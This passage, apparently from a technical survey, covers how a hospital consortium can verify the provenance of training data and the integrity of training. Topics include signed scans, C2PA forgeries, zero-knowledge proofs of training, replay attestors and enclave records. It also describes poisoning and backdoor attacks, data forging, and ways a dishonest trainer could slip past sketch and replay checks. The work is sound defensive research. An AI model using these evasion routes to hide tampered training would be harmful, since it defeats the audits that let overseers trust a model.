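The hospital has to encrypt the signatures too. Otherwise, someone with a copy of the politician's scan could test it against the signatures and learn that the scan was in the pool.

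If a technician at the tenth hospital changes 250 labels from "tumour" to "healthy", the radiologist's signatures no longer match, so the enclave rejects all 250 records. Filters often miss clean-label attacks that alter pixels, but the scanner's signature stops these too.

### What to sign besides the image

The best-known format for signing images is C2PA, an industry standard that several camera makers and AI companies use. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera or program collects statements about a file, such as when and how it was made, and signs them together as a manifest. A hash in the manifest ties the statements to the image.

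An attacker can easily forge any data that the signature doesn't cover. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an attacker can replace a C2PA timestamp because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They also changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores the location in an unprotected part of the file. A certified checking program displayed the false location without a warning. The hospitals should therefore include the time, device and label in the signed record.

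Labels need extra care because people often add them long after the scan, and a biopsy may later show that the first diagnosis was wrong. C2PA allows for later additions and corrections with "update manifests", which add a new signed statement without altering the image. The ordinary C2PA signature comes from the maker of the device or software, but *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension from Creator Assertions, lets a named person or institution sign for their own role. A radiologist could then sign as the labeller.

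A hostile hospital could still upload the original diagnosis without the signed correction, or omit inconvenient scans, because a signature on one record can't show that another is missing.

### Who holds the key

| Source of the signature | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key in the scanner | This device signed the image | The hospital has physical access to the device |
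| Hospital's or radiologist's key | The hospital or a named person approved the record | They can sign false records |
| C2PA manifest | Nobody has changed the signed history | It is only as reliable as the signer and the checking software |
| DECO or TLSNotary | A given website sent the data | The website's data may be wrong |

An institutional key is the easiest to introduce, and it works for scans already in the archive. However, a signature that the hospital adds today to a ten-year-old scan doesn't show what happened to the scan in the previous ten years.

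A hardware key protects the scan from the start only if the image really came from the sensor. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that most cameras send images from the sensor to the processor without encryption or authentication. Someone can connect a commercially available adapter at that point and feed in a fabricated video, which the camera then signs as if it had recorded it. Jang proposes that the sensor and processor authenticate each other, and that the sensor encrypt and number every frame. An enclave inside the device would then process and sign the image.

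Keeping the signing key in that enclave would also make it harder to steal. Jang recounts that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised both companies' authentication systems. With a stolen scanner key, the tenth hospital could sign any image.

An attacker may not need to steal the key. In September 2025, PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported that Adam Horshack had got a genuine Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He did this by putting the picture into a Nikon image file and exploiting a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

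Revocation works only if the software that verifies signatures checks for it, and C2PA makes that check optional. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one certified program still reported the forged image's signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The ten hospitals can avoid such disagreements because the enclave runs the same verification code for everyone. But the cloud operator could withhold news of a revocation, so the hospitals should supply the current revocation list themselves at the start of each session.

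Once a scanner's key has leaked, the enclave also needs trustworthy timestamps to identify the signatures made before the leak. Without them, the hospital may lose years of good scans. Expiry causes a similar problem. A signed image from Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

### Proving that data came from a website

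Some data come from outside databases that do not sign their records. Suppose the tenth hospital wants to prove that a diagnosis came from a national cancer registry's website. The website uses TLS, the encryption behind "https", which assures the hospital that it is connected to the registry. But TLS gives the hospital and the website the same secret key for the messages they exchange. The hospital could use that key to forge the registry's answer, so it cannot use its record of the exchange to prove to anyone else what the registry sent.

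Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solve this by splitting the hospital's side of the key between the hospital and a verifier:

1. The hospital and the verifier set up the connection to the website together, using secure multi-party computation. The website sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The website answers. The hospital commits to the encrypted answer before it receives the verifier's part of the key, so it can no longer substitute a forgery.
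3. The hospital reveals a chosen part of the answer, or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge. It might reveal the diagnosis but not the patient's name.

The hospital must also prove where the revealed text appeared in the registry's answer. If the registry lists "tumour" under family history and "healthy" under diagnosis, a dishonest hospital could reveal only "tumour" and present it as the diagnosis. DECO prevents this by checking the structure of the answer. In a test over a long-distance network, setting up the connection took 2.85 seconds and sending the query took another 2.52 seconds. The proofs for three sample applications took 3 to 13 seconds.

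TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, uses the same general approach. A general-purpose "notary" can take the verifier's place and sign the result, which the hospital can then show to anyone who trusts the notary not to collude with the hospital. DECO's design covers both TLS 1.2 and the newer TLS 1.3, but TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, and PSE's *TLSNotary* roadmap listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused in May 2026.

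The joint computation generates far more traffic than the data themselves. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) used a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte answer. The hospital's side uploaded about 30 megabytes, and the whole exchange took 3.6 seconds on fibre and 14.5 seconds on cable. Fetching 10,000 diagnoses one at a time would take about ten hours on fibre and require about 300 gigabytes of uploads.

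A faster "proxy mode" takes 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. The verifier relays and records the encrypted messages between the hospital and the website, and the hospital later proves in zero knowledge what they contained. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains that this is safe only if nobody can redirect the verifier's connection to a fake website.

A consortium that already trusts an enclave can more simply let the enclave log in to the registry and fetch the records. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier systems of this kind, and warn that a broken enclave could leak the login details.

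DECO assumes that the website is honest. If the tenth hospital runs the database, it can enter 250 false diagnoses and then produce a valid proof that its server sent them.

### Checking a signature on a hidden record

The enclave can check a signature as any computer would, because it has the decrypted scan. Without an enclave, the hospital can publish a commitment $C$ to the scan and prove in zero knowledge that it knows a scan $x$, a random number $r$ and a signature $s$ such that

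$$C=\mathrm{commit}(x,r)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Verify}(pk,s,x)=\text{true},$$

where $pk$ is the scanner's public key.

*ZK-IMG* (2022) extends this to edited images. It proves that an image results from permitted edits to a camera's signed original, and it can keep the original, or both images, hidden. In one version of the scheme, the owner publishes the original's signature and hash, so someone who already has a copy of the original could recognise it. In *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025) consider such systems flexible but inefficient, with large proofs that are slow to check.

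Proving a fact about a single signed detail requires much less work. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) shows how to prove that a hidden location lies within a given distance of a public point. On a laptop, a proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check, and was 768 bytes long. A hospital could similarly prove that a scan's hidden date falls within the study period. However, the proof as defined in the paper applies to a new commitment to the hidden value, so a complete system would also have to prove that the committed value is the one the camera signed.

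### Cropping and recoding

Hospitals often crop, resize or compress scans before training, and any of these changes invalidates an ordinary signature even if the picture looks the same. When training runs in a central enclave, the easiest solution is for the hospital to upload the signed original and for the attested code to check the signature before making the changes.

This doesn't work if the hospital has to remove something before the upload, such as a patient's name printed in the margin. Perazzo and colleagues offer a signature that survives cropping. The scanner divides the image into blocks $x_{ij}$, picks a fresh secret key $k$ for the image and signs every block with its position:

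$$S_{ij}=k\cdot H(i\,|\,j\,|\,x_{ij}).$$

Here $H$ converts the block and its position into a point on an elliptic curve. The scanner's permanent key signs the image's dimensions and the public key that matches $k$. To crop the image, the hospital adds up the signatures of the blocks it keeps:

$$S''=\sum_{\text{kept blocks}}S_{ij}.$$

Anyone can check this sum against the remaining blocks, and its size doesn't depend on how many remain. The hospital doesn't need the scanner's private key, and it can't insert a block from another scan because each image has its own $k$.

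The scanner has to produce many signatures, though. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a scan of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels needs 65,536 of them. Larger blocks reduce the number but make cropping less precise. The method doesn't permit resizing or further compression, and the team says that finding an efficient scheme that allows both cropping and compression is an open problem.

A hospital could also use cropping as an attack, by cutting away the part of a scan that shows the tumour and signing the rest as "healthy". The scanner's signature would still be valid. The enclave could use the signed dimensions and block positions to calculate how much was removed, so the consortium could limit cropping to a narrow margin.

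### SLAPP: from the sensor to the model update

In federated learning, an enclave in each hospital can prove that it ran the agreed training code, but the hospital still chooses the data. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *SLAPP*, close this gap for small devices such as smart meters by proving that every training record came from the sensor. They use TrustZone-M, a feature of cheap processors that separates a small trusted area from the ordinary software. The device has to prove three kinds of operation:

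- **Setup:** it empties its training dataset.
- **Collect:** it reads the sensor and adds the reading to the dataset, as many times as necessary.
- **Train:** it trains the model it received on that dataset and returns the result.

For each operation, the server sends a signed and numbered request. The trusted code checks the request, blocks interruptions, hashes the device's software and starts the requested function. Before using the dataset, the function calls the trusted code to compare the dataset's hash with the one stored after the previous operation. When the function finishes, the trusted code stores the dataset's new hash and signs the result together with the hash of the software and the request. If malware alters a reading between operations, the dataset hashes don't match and the device can't produce a valid proof.

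The test device had a 110-megahertz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory. A simple operation took about 0.67 seconds with a secret key shared with the server, about 1 second with ordinary public-key signatures, and about 20 seconds with signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Hashing the software took most of the 0.67 seconds. When local training took 23 seconds, SLAPP added about 0.6 seconds, or roughly 3%. It detected all the simulated attacks, which altered the code, the stored readings or the results.

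SLAPP assumes the attacker can change software but not the hardware or the device's surroundings. Somebody who plugs a heater into the metered circuit will produce false data with a valid proof. The test also avoided the labelling problem, because the model predicted electricity use an hour ahead and the next reading supplied the correct answer. A medical scan needs a radiologist to label it, so a similar system for scanners would protect the image but not the diagnosis.

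### Sentry: checking signed datasets as they load

A hospital may prefer to sign its whole dataset once instead of signing each record for the consortium. (The next section covers such dataset-wide commitments in detail.) But training shuffles the scans of all ten hospitals together, and an ordinary hash of a dataset depends on the order of its records. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, therefore use a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual records $M_i$:

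$$\mathrm{LtHash}(M_1,\dots,M_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(M_i)\bmod q .$$

If $q$ were 100 and three records had the hashes 37, 85 and 60, the total would be 182, or 82 modulo 100, regardless of the order in which they were added. Real hashes are much longer, and Sentry adds them in 32 separate parts.

The GPU hashes each record as its mixed batch arrives and adds the hash to a running total for the contributor who supplied the record. After the last batch, it checks each total against that contributor's signature.

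In tests with 16 contributors, these checks took 13% of the data-loading time for 50,000 small images and 5% for 40,000 texts. When an ordinary processor ran the checks, they took 41% and 76%. Increasing the number of contributors from 1 to 128 made the checks only 15% slower, and verifying all 128 signatures at the end took 128 milliseconds.

Sentry can check the totals only after loading every record, so the model may already have trained on altered data when a check fails. The enclave should withhold the model until all the signatures have passed. As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the hash covers an image's pixels but not its label, so someone could switch two labels without changing the total. Hashing each image together with its label would fix that. Sentry assumes that contributors are honest and protects their data from tampering by others, so it would help a compromised hospital only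 if the hospital signed its data before the attacker got in.

### Genuine signatures on false data

A hostile hospital can poison the training data without breaking any of these systems. Its radiologist can sign 250 wrong diagnoses, or its staff can tape a small metal marker to 250 healthy patients before scanning them. The marked scans would contain a backdoor trigger but have correct labels and genuine signatures from the scanner and the radiologist. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid C2PA signature ties statements to a key but doesn't certify that they are true.

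Signatures do make such an attack take more work. One person with a short program could add the marker to 250 unsigned files, but if the files must be signed, the attacker needs to run 250 real scanning sessions or tamper with the scanner, and probably needs help from several employees. The signed records also identify the scanner and the radiologist, which would help a later investigation.

### What the security agencies recommend

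In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published guidance jointly with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations:

- sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version;
- use signature methods that resist quantum computers;
- record where data came from and every change to them in a signed ledger that allows additions but no alterations;
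- store permanently cropped or resized data as a new entry and document the change;
- track the origin of media with content credentials such as C2PA's, while recognising that these don't show whether the content is true;
- verify the database's certificate before each training run.

Quantum-resistant signatures took about 20 times as long as ordinary ones on SLAPP's tiny processor, which would be a burden for it. The extra work should matter much less on a hospital's far more powerful computers.

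If the certificate check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database. In a consortium, this would let any one hospital block the training. The enclave could instead exclude the data of the hospital whose signature failed and notify that hospital so it can investigate.

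## Committing to a dataset and proving what was trained on

Even if all 10,000 of its scans have valid signatures, the tenth hospital could later lie about which scans it contributed. If the joint model turns out to have a backdoor, the hospital could give investigators a different set of 10,000 signed scans, all of them clean, and claim it had contributed those. A dataset commitment, which is a short value published before training, prevents this by binding the hospital to one exact dataset without revealing it. The consortium can also ask for evidence that the finished model was trained on the committed data, but that evidence is much harder to provide.

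### Salted hashes

The simplest commitment to a record $x$ is a hash of the record together with a salt, a long random number $r$ that the hospital keeps secret:

$$c=H(r\,|\,x).$$

The hospital publishes $c$. To open the commitment later, it reveals $r$ and $x$, and anyone can recompute the hash. With a good hash function, nobody can find a different record and salt that give the same $c$.

Without the salt, anyone who can guess the record can test the guess against the hash. If $x$ consists of a nine-digit patient number and the label "tumour" or "healthy", there are only two billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. A scan has too many pixels to guess, but anyone with a copy could hash it and check for a match, as with unencrypted signatures. A 128-bit salt makes both attacks infeasible. Each record needs its own salt, because otherwise opening one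 record would expose all the others to guessing.

### Merkle trees

The hospital could publish 10,000 separate hashes, but a Merkle tree condenses them into one. With four records, it works like this:

1. The hospital hashes each record with its own salt, which gives $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$.
2. It hashes them in pairs: $h_{12}=H(h_1\,|\,h_2)$ and $h_{34}=H(h_3\,|\,h_4)$.
3. It hashes the two results together and publishes the root, $R=H(h_{12}\,|\,h_{34})$.

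Changing any record changes the root. If the hospital has to prove that the third record was in its dataset, it reveals that record and its salt, along with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The investigator computes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and compares the result with the published $R$. The other three records stay hidden, but the fourth still needs its salt to protect it because the proof reveals $h_4$. For 10,000 scans, an inclusion proof needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

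Two copies of the same scan have different hashes if their salts differ, so the tree doesn't show whether a hospital has uploaded its archive twice. The enclave has to look for duplicates in the decrypted scans.

### Multiset hashes

A Merkle root depends on the order of the records. A multiset hash, such as Sentry's lattice hash, doesn't, but it still counts repeats.

If three records have the hashes 17, 58 and 40, their sum modulo 101 is 14 in any order. If the first record appears twice, the total becomes 31.

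This toy version is insecure because it has only 101 possible totals. An attacker who wants to replace the record with hash 58 can take a poisoned scan and keep altering an unimportant pixel until the scan also hashes to 58, which takes about 100 tries. Ordinary 256-bit hashes would not be enough to fix this, because an attacker who can choose many records at once can search for a combination with the right total, which is far easier than matching a single hash. Practical lattice hashes therefore use thousands of bits.

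A multiset hash is well suited to checking that training loaded exactly the committed records, while a Merkle tree is better for examining single records afterwards. A consortium could reasonably publish both.

### Proving every training step

A commitment fixes the dataset but doesn't show that anyone trained on it. A zero-knowledge proof of training does. The trainer proves that it knows a dataset $D$, final weights $\theta_T$ and salts $r$ and $r'$ such that

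$$c=\mathrm{commit}(D,r),\qquad \theta_T=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_0,D,s),\qquad c'=\mathrm{commit}(\theta_T,r').$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the agreed starting model, and $s$ contains the settings and the seed for all random choices. In words, running this algorithm on the committed data produces these weights.

The proof has to cover all the arithmetic in training, so producing it takes far longer than the training itself. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which took 22 minutes to prove each iteration for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. This was 43 times faster than general-purpose methods. Each new proof covers the whole run so far, so only the latest one needs checking. It is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasts.

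One pass over the ten hospitals' 100,000 scans would take 6,250 such iterations, or about three months of proving. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) quotes a lower figure for Kaizen, 882 seconds per iteration, but the pass would still take two months. The method in *zkLLMPoT* certifies the outcome of a training run. According to the paper's comparison, it does this for a much larger language model in less time than the earlier systems need for one iteration.

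Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, also prove every step but change far fewer parameters. They freeze a pre-trained language model and train only LoRA adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product the model adds to a frozen matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

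Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the starting model, the Merkle root of the dataset and the hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the data sources, the preprocessing code and the training settings. For each step, the trainer then proves that:

- the batch came from the committed dataset;
- the loss and the gradients follow from that batch and the current weights;
- the optimizer updated the adapters according to the manifest;
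- the step started from the weights that the previous step produced.

The system combines the step proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop checked in 181 milliseconds. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for texts of 2,048 tokens. One pass over 100,000 text records in batches of 64 would take just over seven hours to prove at rank 8. The approximations that make the proofs possible raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

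However, the paper does not name the base model or give its size. Computing the adapters' gradients also requires a pass through the frozen model, so the proving time should depend heavily on that model's size, and the seven-hour figure may not apply to the model a consortium wants to use.

The manifest can also set quotas, such as a limit of 5% medical records per pass, and the proof shows that training stayed within them. A consortium could use this to cap each hospital's share of the training batches. The trainer can hide which records it selected, which adds 6.4% to the proving time. Otherwise, it reveals the records' hashes, which Akgül and colleagues define without a salt, so hospitals would have to add one.

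### Proving a link to authorised data

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid most of this work by not proving the training. In their system, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of each dataset, including the root of a hash tree over its records. A company fine-tunes a model on one of these datasets. With each answer the model gives, the company proves that:

- it has a valid signature on a hidden dataset description;
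- it correctly calculated the difference $\Delta W$ between the fine-tuned and original weights;
- it correctly calculated a fingerprint of $\Delta W$ using random numbers derived from the signature and the description;
- the proof belongs to this question and this answer.

None of these statements establishes that training on the signed dataset produced $\Delta W$. Suppose the weight changes in one layer are $(2,-1)$ and the random numbers are $(3,5)$. The fingerprint is $2\cdot3-1\cdot5=1$. If the company had secretly trained on other data and obtained $(1,4)$, the fingerprint would be 23, and the proof would be just as valid.

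Namazi and colleagues write that a valid proof implies that the authorised data influenced the weights. But their formal definition of forgery covers only descriptions that the authority never signed, so it doesn't cover a company that has a signed description but ignores the dataset. They suggest combining their system with a proof of training such as Kaizen, which would cover this case but bring back the long proving times. On its own, their proof still commits the company to a claim that it can't later change without detection.

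The test used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. Producing a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds on a laptop, although a comparison elsewhere in the paper gives 122 seconds.

### Recording all steps and repeating a few

A consortium can accept weaker evidence that takes much less work to produce. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a ledger that contains the Merkle root of the training documents, the batch used at each step and a commitment to the weights after each step. The ledger makes later changes to these records detectable but doesn't prove that anyone carried out the steps correctly. *OVIG* (2026) adds audits of stretches of training chosen at random, only after the trainer has committed to the whole run. It doesn't keep the data private during a dispute, so it is unsuitable for patients' scans.

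Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the audits take place on the trainer's own computer during training. A protected program, the attestor, produces a certificate in this way:

1. Before each step, it records a sketch of the model's parameters, a hash of the optimizer's internal state and hashes of the batch.
2. The trainer carries out the step, and the attestor records a new sketch and a new hash.
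3. The attestor derives a random-looking number from these records. With a probability of 1%, the number selects the step for a replay. The trainer can't predict this before committing to the result.
4. For a selected step, the attestor restores the earlier state, applies the agreed update to the recorded batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one with a hash.

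The sketch makes it practical to record the parameters at every step. The attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with only a few columns to get the sketch, then hashes it. Suppose a row has two weights and its sketch is $0.6\,\theta_1+0.8\,\theta_2$. If the trainer raises $\theta_1$ by 1, the sketch rises by 0.6. To cancel that change, the trainer must also lower $\theta_2$ by 0.75. In general, if the random matrix has $l$ columns, the trainer must alter at least $l+1$ weights in any row it changes to leave the sketch unchanged.

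Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. On two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These conditions were favourable because the GPUs could copy data for the audit while communicating with each other.

Undeclared training data normally change the optimizer's state, so a replay should expose them. If an operator adds undeclared data to $k$ steps and each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that the attestor replays none of them is $0.99^k$. The attestor would catch the operator 92% of the time if 250 steps were affected, and 99% of the time if 459 were. The experiments spread the extra data evenly over the run. An operator who put all the extra data into one step would face only a 1% chance of a replay, though a single step might not be enough to plant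 a backdoor.

The formal guarantee is weaker still against a trainer that keeps the optimizer's state correct and hides its changes from the sketch. Even a replay then reveals the cheating only if the trainer altered the one parameter that the attestor compares directly. When Liu and Sharma tried to build such an attack on the 100-million-parameter model, they couldn't change its behaviour much without damaging its ordinary performance or disturbing the sketch.

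The bigger weakness is the attestor, an obfuscated program on a machine that the trainer controls. The system relies on the trainer being unable to imitate the attestor, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. Liu and Sharma describe their protection of the surrounding Python software as "best-effort". They say cryptographic proofs of the attestor's own execution could replace the obfuscation, though this would be slower. The attestor could also run in an enclave.

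| System | Model tested | Time | What a valid result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per iteration | Every step followed from the committed data |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model of unstated size, adapters only | 17–31 seconds per step | Every adapter update followed from the committed data, within a small tolerance |
| ZKPROV | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 1.45 or 122 seconds per proof | The company has a signed dataset description and has committed to its weight changes |
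| Training Witnesses | Language models, up to 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% longer training | The recorded steps passed random replays, if the attestor was intact |

### Showing that data were not used

A hospital that withdraws its records before training may later want to know whether the consortium used them anyway. Under certain conditions, the certificate from Training Witnesses can settle this. It contains hashes of every short run of tokens in every batch, so a verifier can search it for a given text. Since the certificate should cover every update, finding no match is evidence that the trainer didn't use the text. An inclusion proof can't settle the question because it only shows that a record is present.

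If the trainer discloses the training data, the procedure and the weights, a verifier can check which samples the run used and that a given sample was absent. If the trainer discloses only the weights and the evaluation data, the verifier can still check that the evaluation data were absent from training. A verifier that can only query the model cannot check which samples were used or that any were absent.

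Liu and Sharma make no claim about what the starting model contains, so an operator could train a model on the withdrawn records, present it as the starting point and then obtain a clean certificate for the fine-tuning. To prevent this, the hospitals would need to start from random weights with an agreed seed, or from a model whose history they trust. The search also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased radiology report, and a similar search for images would miss a scan with a single altered pixel.

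The certificate also creates a privacy problem. Anyone who has it and a copy of the politician's radiology report could find out whether the report was in the pool, without the uncertainty of ordinary membership inference. A consortium should therefore keep the certificate in an enclave and let each hospital search only for its own records.

### Can different data produce the same training record?

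A record of training is good evidence only if other data couldn't have produced it. In a data forging attack, a dishonest operator waits until training is over, then replaces a batch in the record with a different one that would have changed the parameters in almost the same way. The operator might replace the politician's scan with a similar one and then claim that the scan was never in the training data.

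A verifier checks the record by repeating its steps. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the recorded weights before and after a step, $B'$ is the claimed batch and $g$ is the training update, the verifier accepts when

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-g(\theta_t,B')\|\le\epsilon.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is there because an honest recomputation may not match the original exactly. Computers round after each addition, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order the next time, which can change the rounding.

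*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes both sides of the dispute. Thudi and colleagues, who introduced the attack, proved that for any tolerance above zero, the chance that a forgery exists approaches 100% as batches grow. They and later researchers argued that their forgeries were indistinguishable from rounding noise. Baluta and colleagues replied that a verifier with the original hardware, software and random seeds should accept no error, and proved that existing forging methods can't produce an exact match.

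Suliman and colleagues measured how large the errors are. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, honest recomputation was off by about $10^{-8}$ on the same GPU and $10^{-7}$ on another model. Forgeries did much worse:

| What the forger replaces | Number format | Error compared with honest recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or 16-bit | At least 10,000 times as large |
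| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One record in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | Similar, or about 10 times as large |

The last row is the worrying one because bfloat16, a less precise format, speeds up training, and an operator who wants to deny using one patient's scan needs to replace only one record per batch. But the scan appears once in every pass over the data, so the operator has to replace it successfully every time. A replacement works best when the model already handles the scan well and learns little from it. This is rarely true early in training, when the errors are larger.

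Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries can't fool a well-informed verifier, but acknowledge that choosing the tolerance is hard. With settings that force a fixed order of calculation, the error was zero on the same GPU and about $10^{-6}$ between two different ones. A verifier that set the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ after testing only its own GPU would reject an honest record from the other. A tolerance loose enough to allow for unknown hardware gives forgers more room.

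Researchers do not yet know whether better forgeries are possible. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may produce exactly the same update if pixels can take any value. Finding one with valid pixel values and labels seems very hard, and they conjecture that it is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) mathematically analyses replacing single records and whole batches, but assumes a smoother loss function than many networks have. For trainers who must prove that they have removed data from a model, *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known forging methods.

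The ten hospitals can avoid most of this problem if, before training, they publish their Merkle roots and a seed that fixes the batch order. The operator then can't choose a convenient replacement afterwards. The hospitals can also agree on one type of GPU and a fixed order of calculation, and then accept no error. Suliman and colleagues concede that medical models may need a rule this strict.

### What a commitment settles in a dispute

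Suppose the hospitals find a backdoor and suspect the tenth hospital. Its Merkle root was public before training, so it can't substitute a clean dataset. If someone produces a suspicious scan with a valid inclusion proof, the hospital can't deny that the scan was part of its contribution. The root also prevents anyone from framing an honest hospital with a forged scan.

The hospital could still refuse to open its commitment, or say it has lost the salts. The consortium agreement should require every member to keep its data and salts for a set period, and should specify what happens to a member that can't produce them. The hospital may not have to open the whole dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the trainer first proves that a committed model came from committed data and later answers auditors' questions about both. The other hospitals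 could learn how many of the tenth hospital's scans contain a certain mark without seeing any of the scans.

Dataset commitments and training proofs don't keep poisoned data out of the pooled dataset. If the tenth hospital labels 250 tumour scans "healthy" before it calculates its Merkle root, every inclusion proof for those scans will be valid, and so will the proof that the faulty model was trained on them.

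## Hardware-signed records of how data was processed

Proving every training step with cryptography can take months, but an enclave can produce similar evidence in little more time than the training itself. The hardware signs a record of each step as it happens, with hashes of the data that went in, the code that ran and the result. An auditor can then link the records to check how the consortium made its model. This evidence is reliable only if the signing key stays secret, and researchers have recently exposed signing keys on both Intel and AMD machines.

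### What attestation at start-up leaves out

When an enclave starts on an AMD server processor, a security coprocessor on the chip hashes the initial memory page by page. Each hash covers the previous one, so changing a single byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final hash. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the final hash typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. It doesn't cover disks the enclave opens later, code it downloads or anything that changes while it runs.

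Confidential federated learning relies on this kind of attestation. Each hospital trains inside an enclave on its own machine, and the enclave attests its code to the server when it connects. Suppose the hospitals have agreed to remove all scans that show a patient's name. The tenth hospital might train on its cleaned scans in the first round and on the originals afterwards. Both sets are on disks that the enclave opens after start-up, so the attestation report is the same either way. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that an auditor with only this report would need to repeat the whole training run to connect it to the finished model.

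### One signed record per step

VerifiableFL is the 2026 version of ExclaveFL, which the first section mentioned. It splits federated training into small tasks and runs each one in its own enclave. After every task, the hardware signs a record that contains:

- hashes of the inputs, each with a name such as "training data" or "model weights";
- a hash of the task's code;
- hashes of the outputs, also with names.

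An AMD attestation report can hold only 64 bytes of the enclave's own data, but that is enough for a hash of the whole record.

The table shows the records that involve the tenth hospital in one round, with short invented hashes. The cleaning happens once, before the first round.

| Task | Input hashes | Code hash | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the scans (hospital) | a1 | c1 | b7 |
| Train (hospital) | b7, m4 | c2 | u3 |
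| Add privacy noise (hospital) | u3 | c3 | w9 |
| Average the updates (server) | w9 and nine others | c4 | g5 |
| Update the model (server) | g5, m4 | c5 | m5 |

An auditor turns the records into a graph:

1. The auditor checks each record's signature against the manufacturer's certificates and ignores any record that fails.
2. Each remaining record becomes a point $v=(\text{in},\text{code},\text{out})$ in the graph.
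3. The auditor draws an arrow from record $y$ back to record $x$ if $x$ produced something that $y$ used, that is, if $y.\text{in}\cap x.\text{out}\neq\emptyset$.
4. The auditor compares the code hashes with the agreed list, and the shape of the graph with the shape that honest training would produce.

If the tenth hospital skips the cleaning, its training record contains a1 instead of b7. No cleaning record has a1 as its output, so the auditor can tell that the hospital trained on uncleaned scans, without seeing any of them. (Whether the cleaning program is any good is a separate question.)

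If the hospital swaps its dataset after the fourth round, the dataset hash in its fifth training record will be different. Running the cleaning program on the new dataset wouldn't hide the swap, because the hash would still change between rounds. The hospital can't alter the disk during a round either. The dataset hash comes from the root of a Merkle tree over the whole disk, and the enclave checks each block against the tree as it reads it.

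Other deviations leave different traces:

- If the hospital skips the privacy noise, the averaging record contains u3 instead of w9. All the hashes still match, but the graph has a step missing.
- If the server leaves out one hospital, the averaging record has only nine inputs.
- If the server sends one hospital a special model to learn more about its data, that hospital's training record contains a model hash that no update task produced.
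- If anybody changes an update on its way to the server, an arrow is missing.

Whoever stores the records doesn't have to be trustworthy, because deleting a necessary record leaves a gap in the graph. The checks also work no matter how many participants are dishonest, whereas Krum and the median need an honest majority.

Each record proves only that the code ran at least once on the stated inputs. A hospital could therefore run a randomized task, such as adding noise, several times and submit the result it likes best. Requiring the hospital to commit to its random seed beforehand would make this harder.

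### Enclaves with no secrets inside

A hospital that runs an enclave on its own machine may be able to infer what is in the enclave's memory from side channels such as timing and memory-access patterns. If it obtains the key that protects the enclave's connection to the server, it can pose as the enclave and send made-up updates. Guo and colleagues therefore designed the exclave, an environment that prevents anyone from changing the code and data inside but doesn't try to hide them. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in the security coprocessor, so a hospital that reads everything else still can't forge a record.

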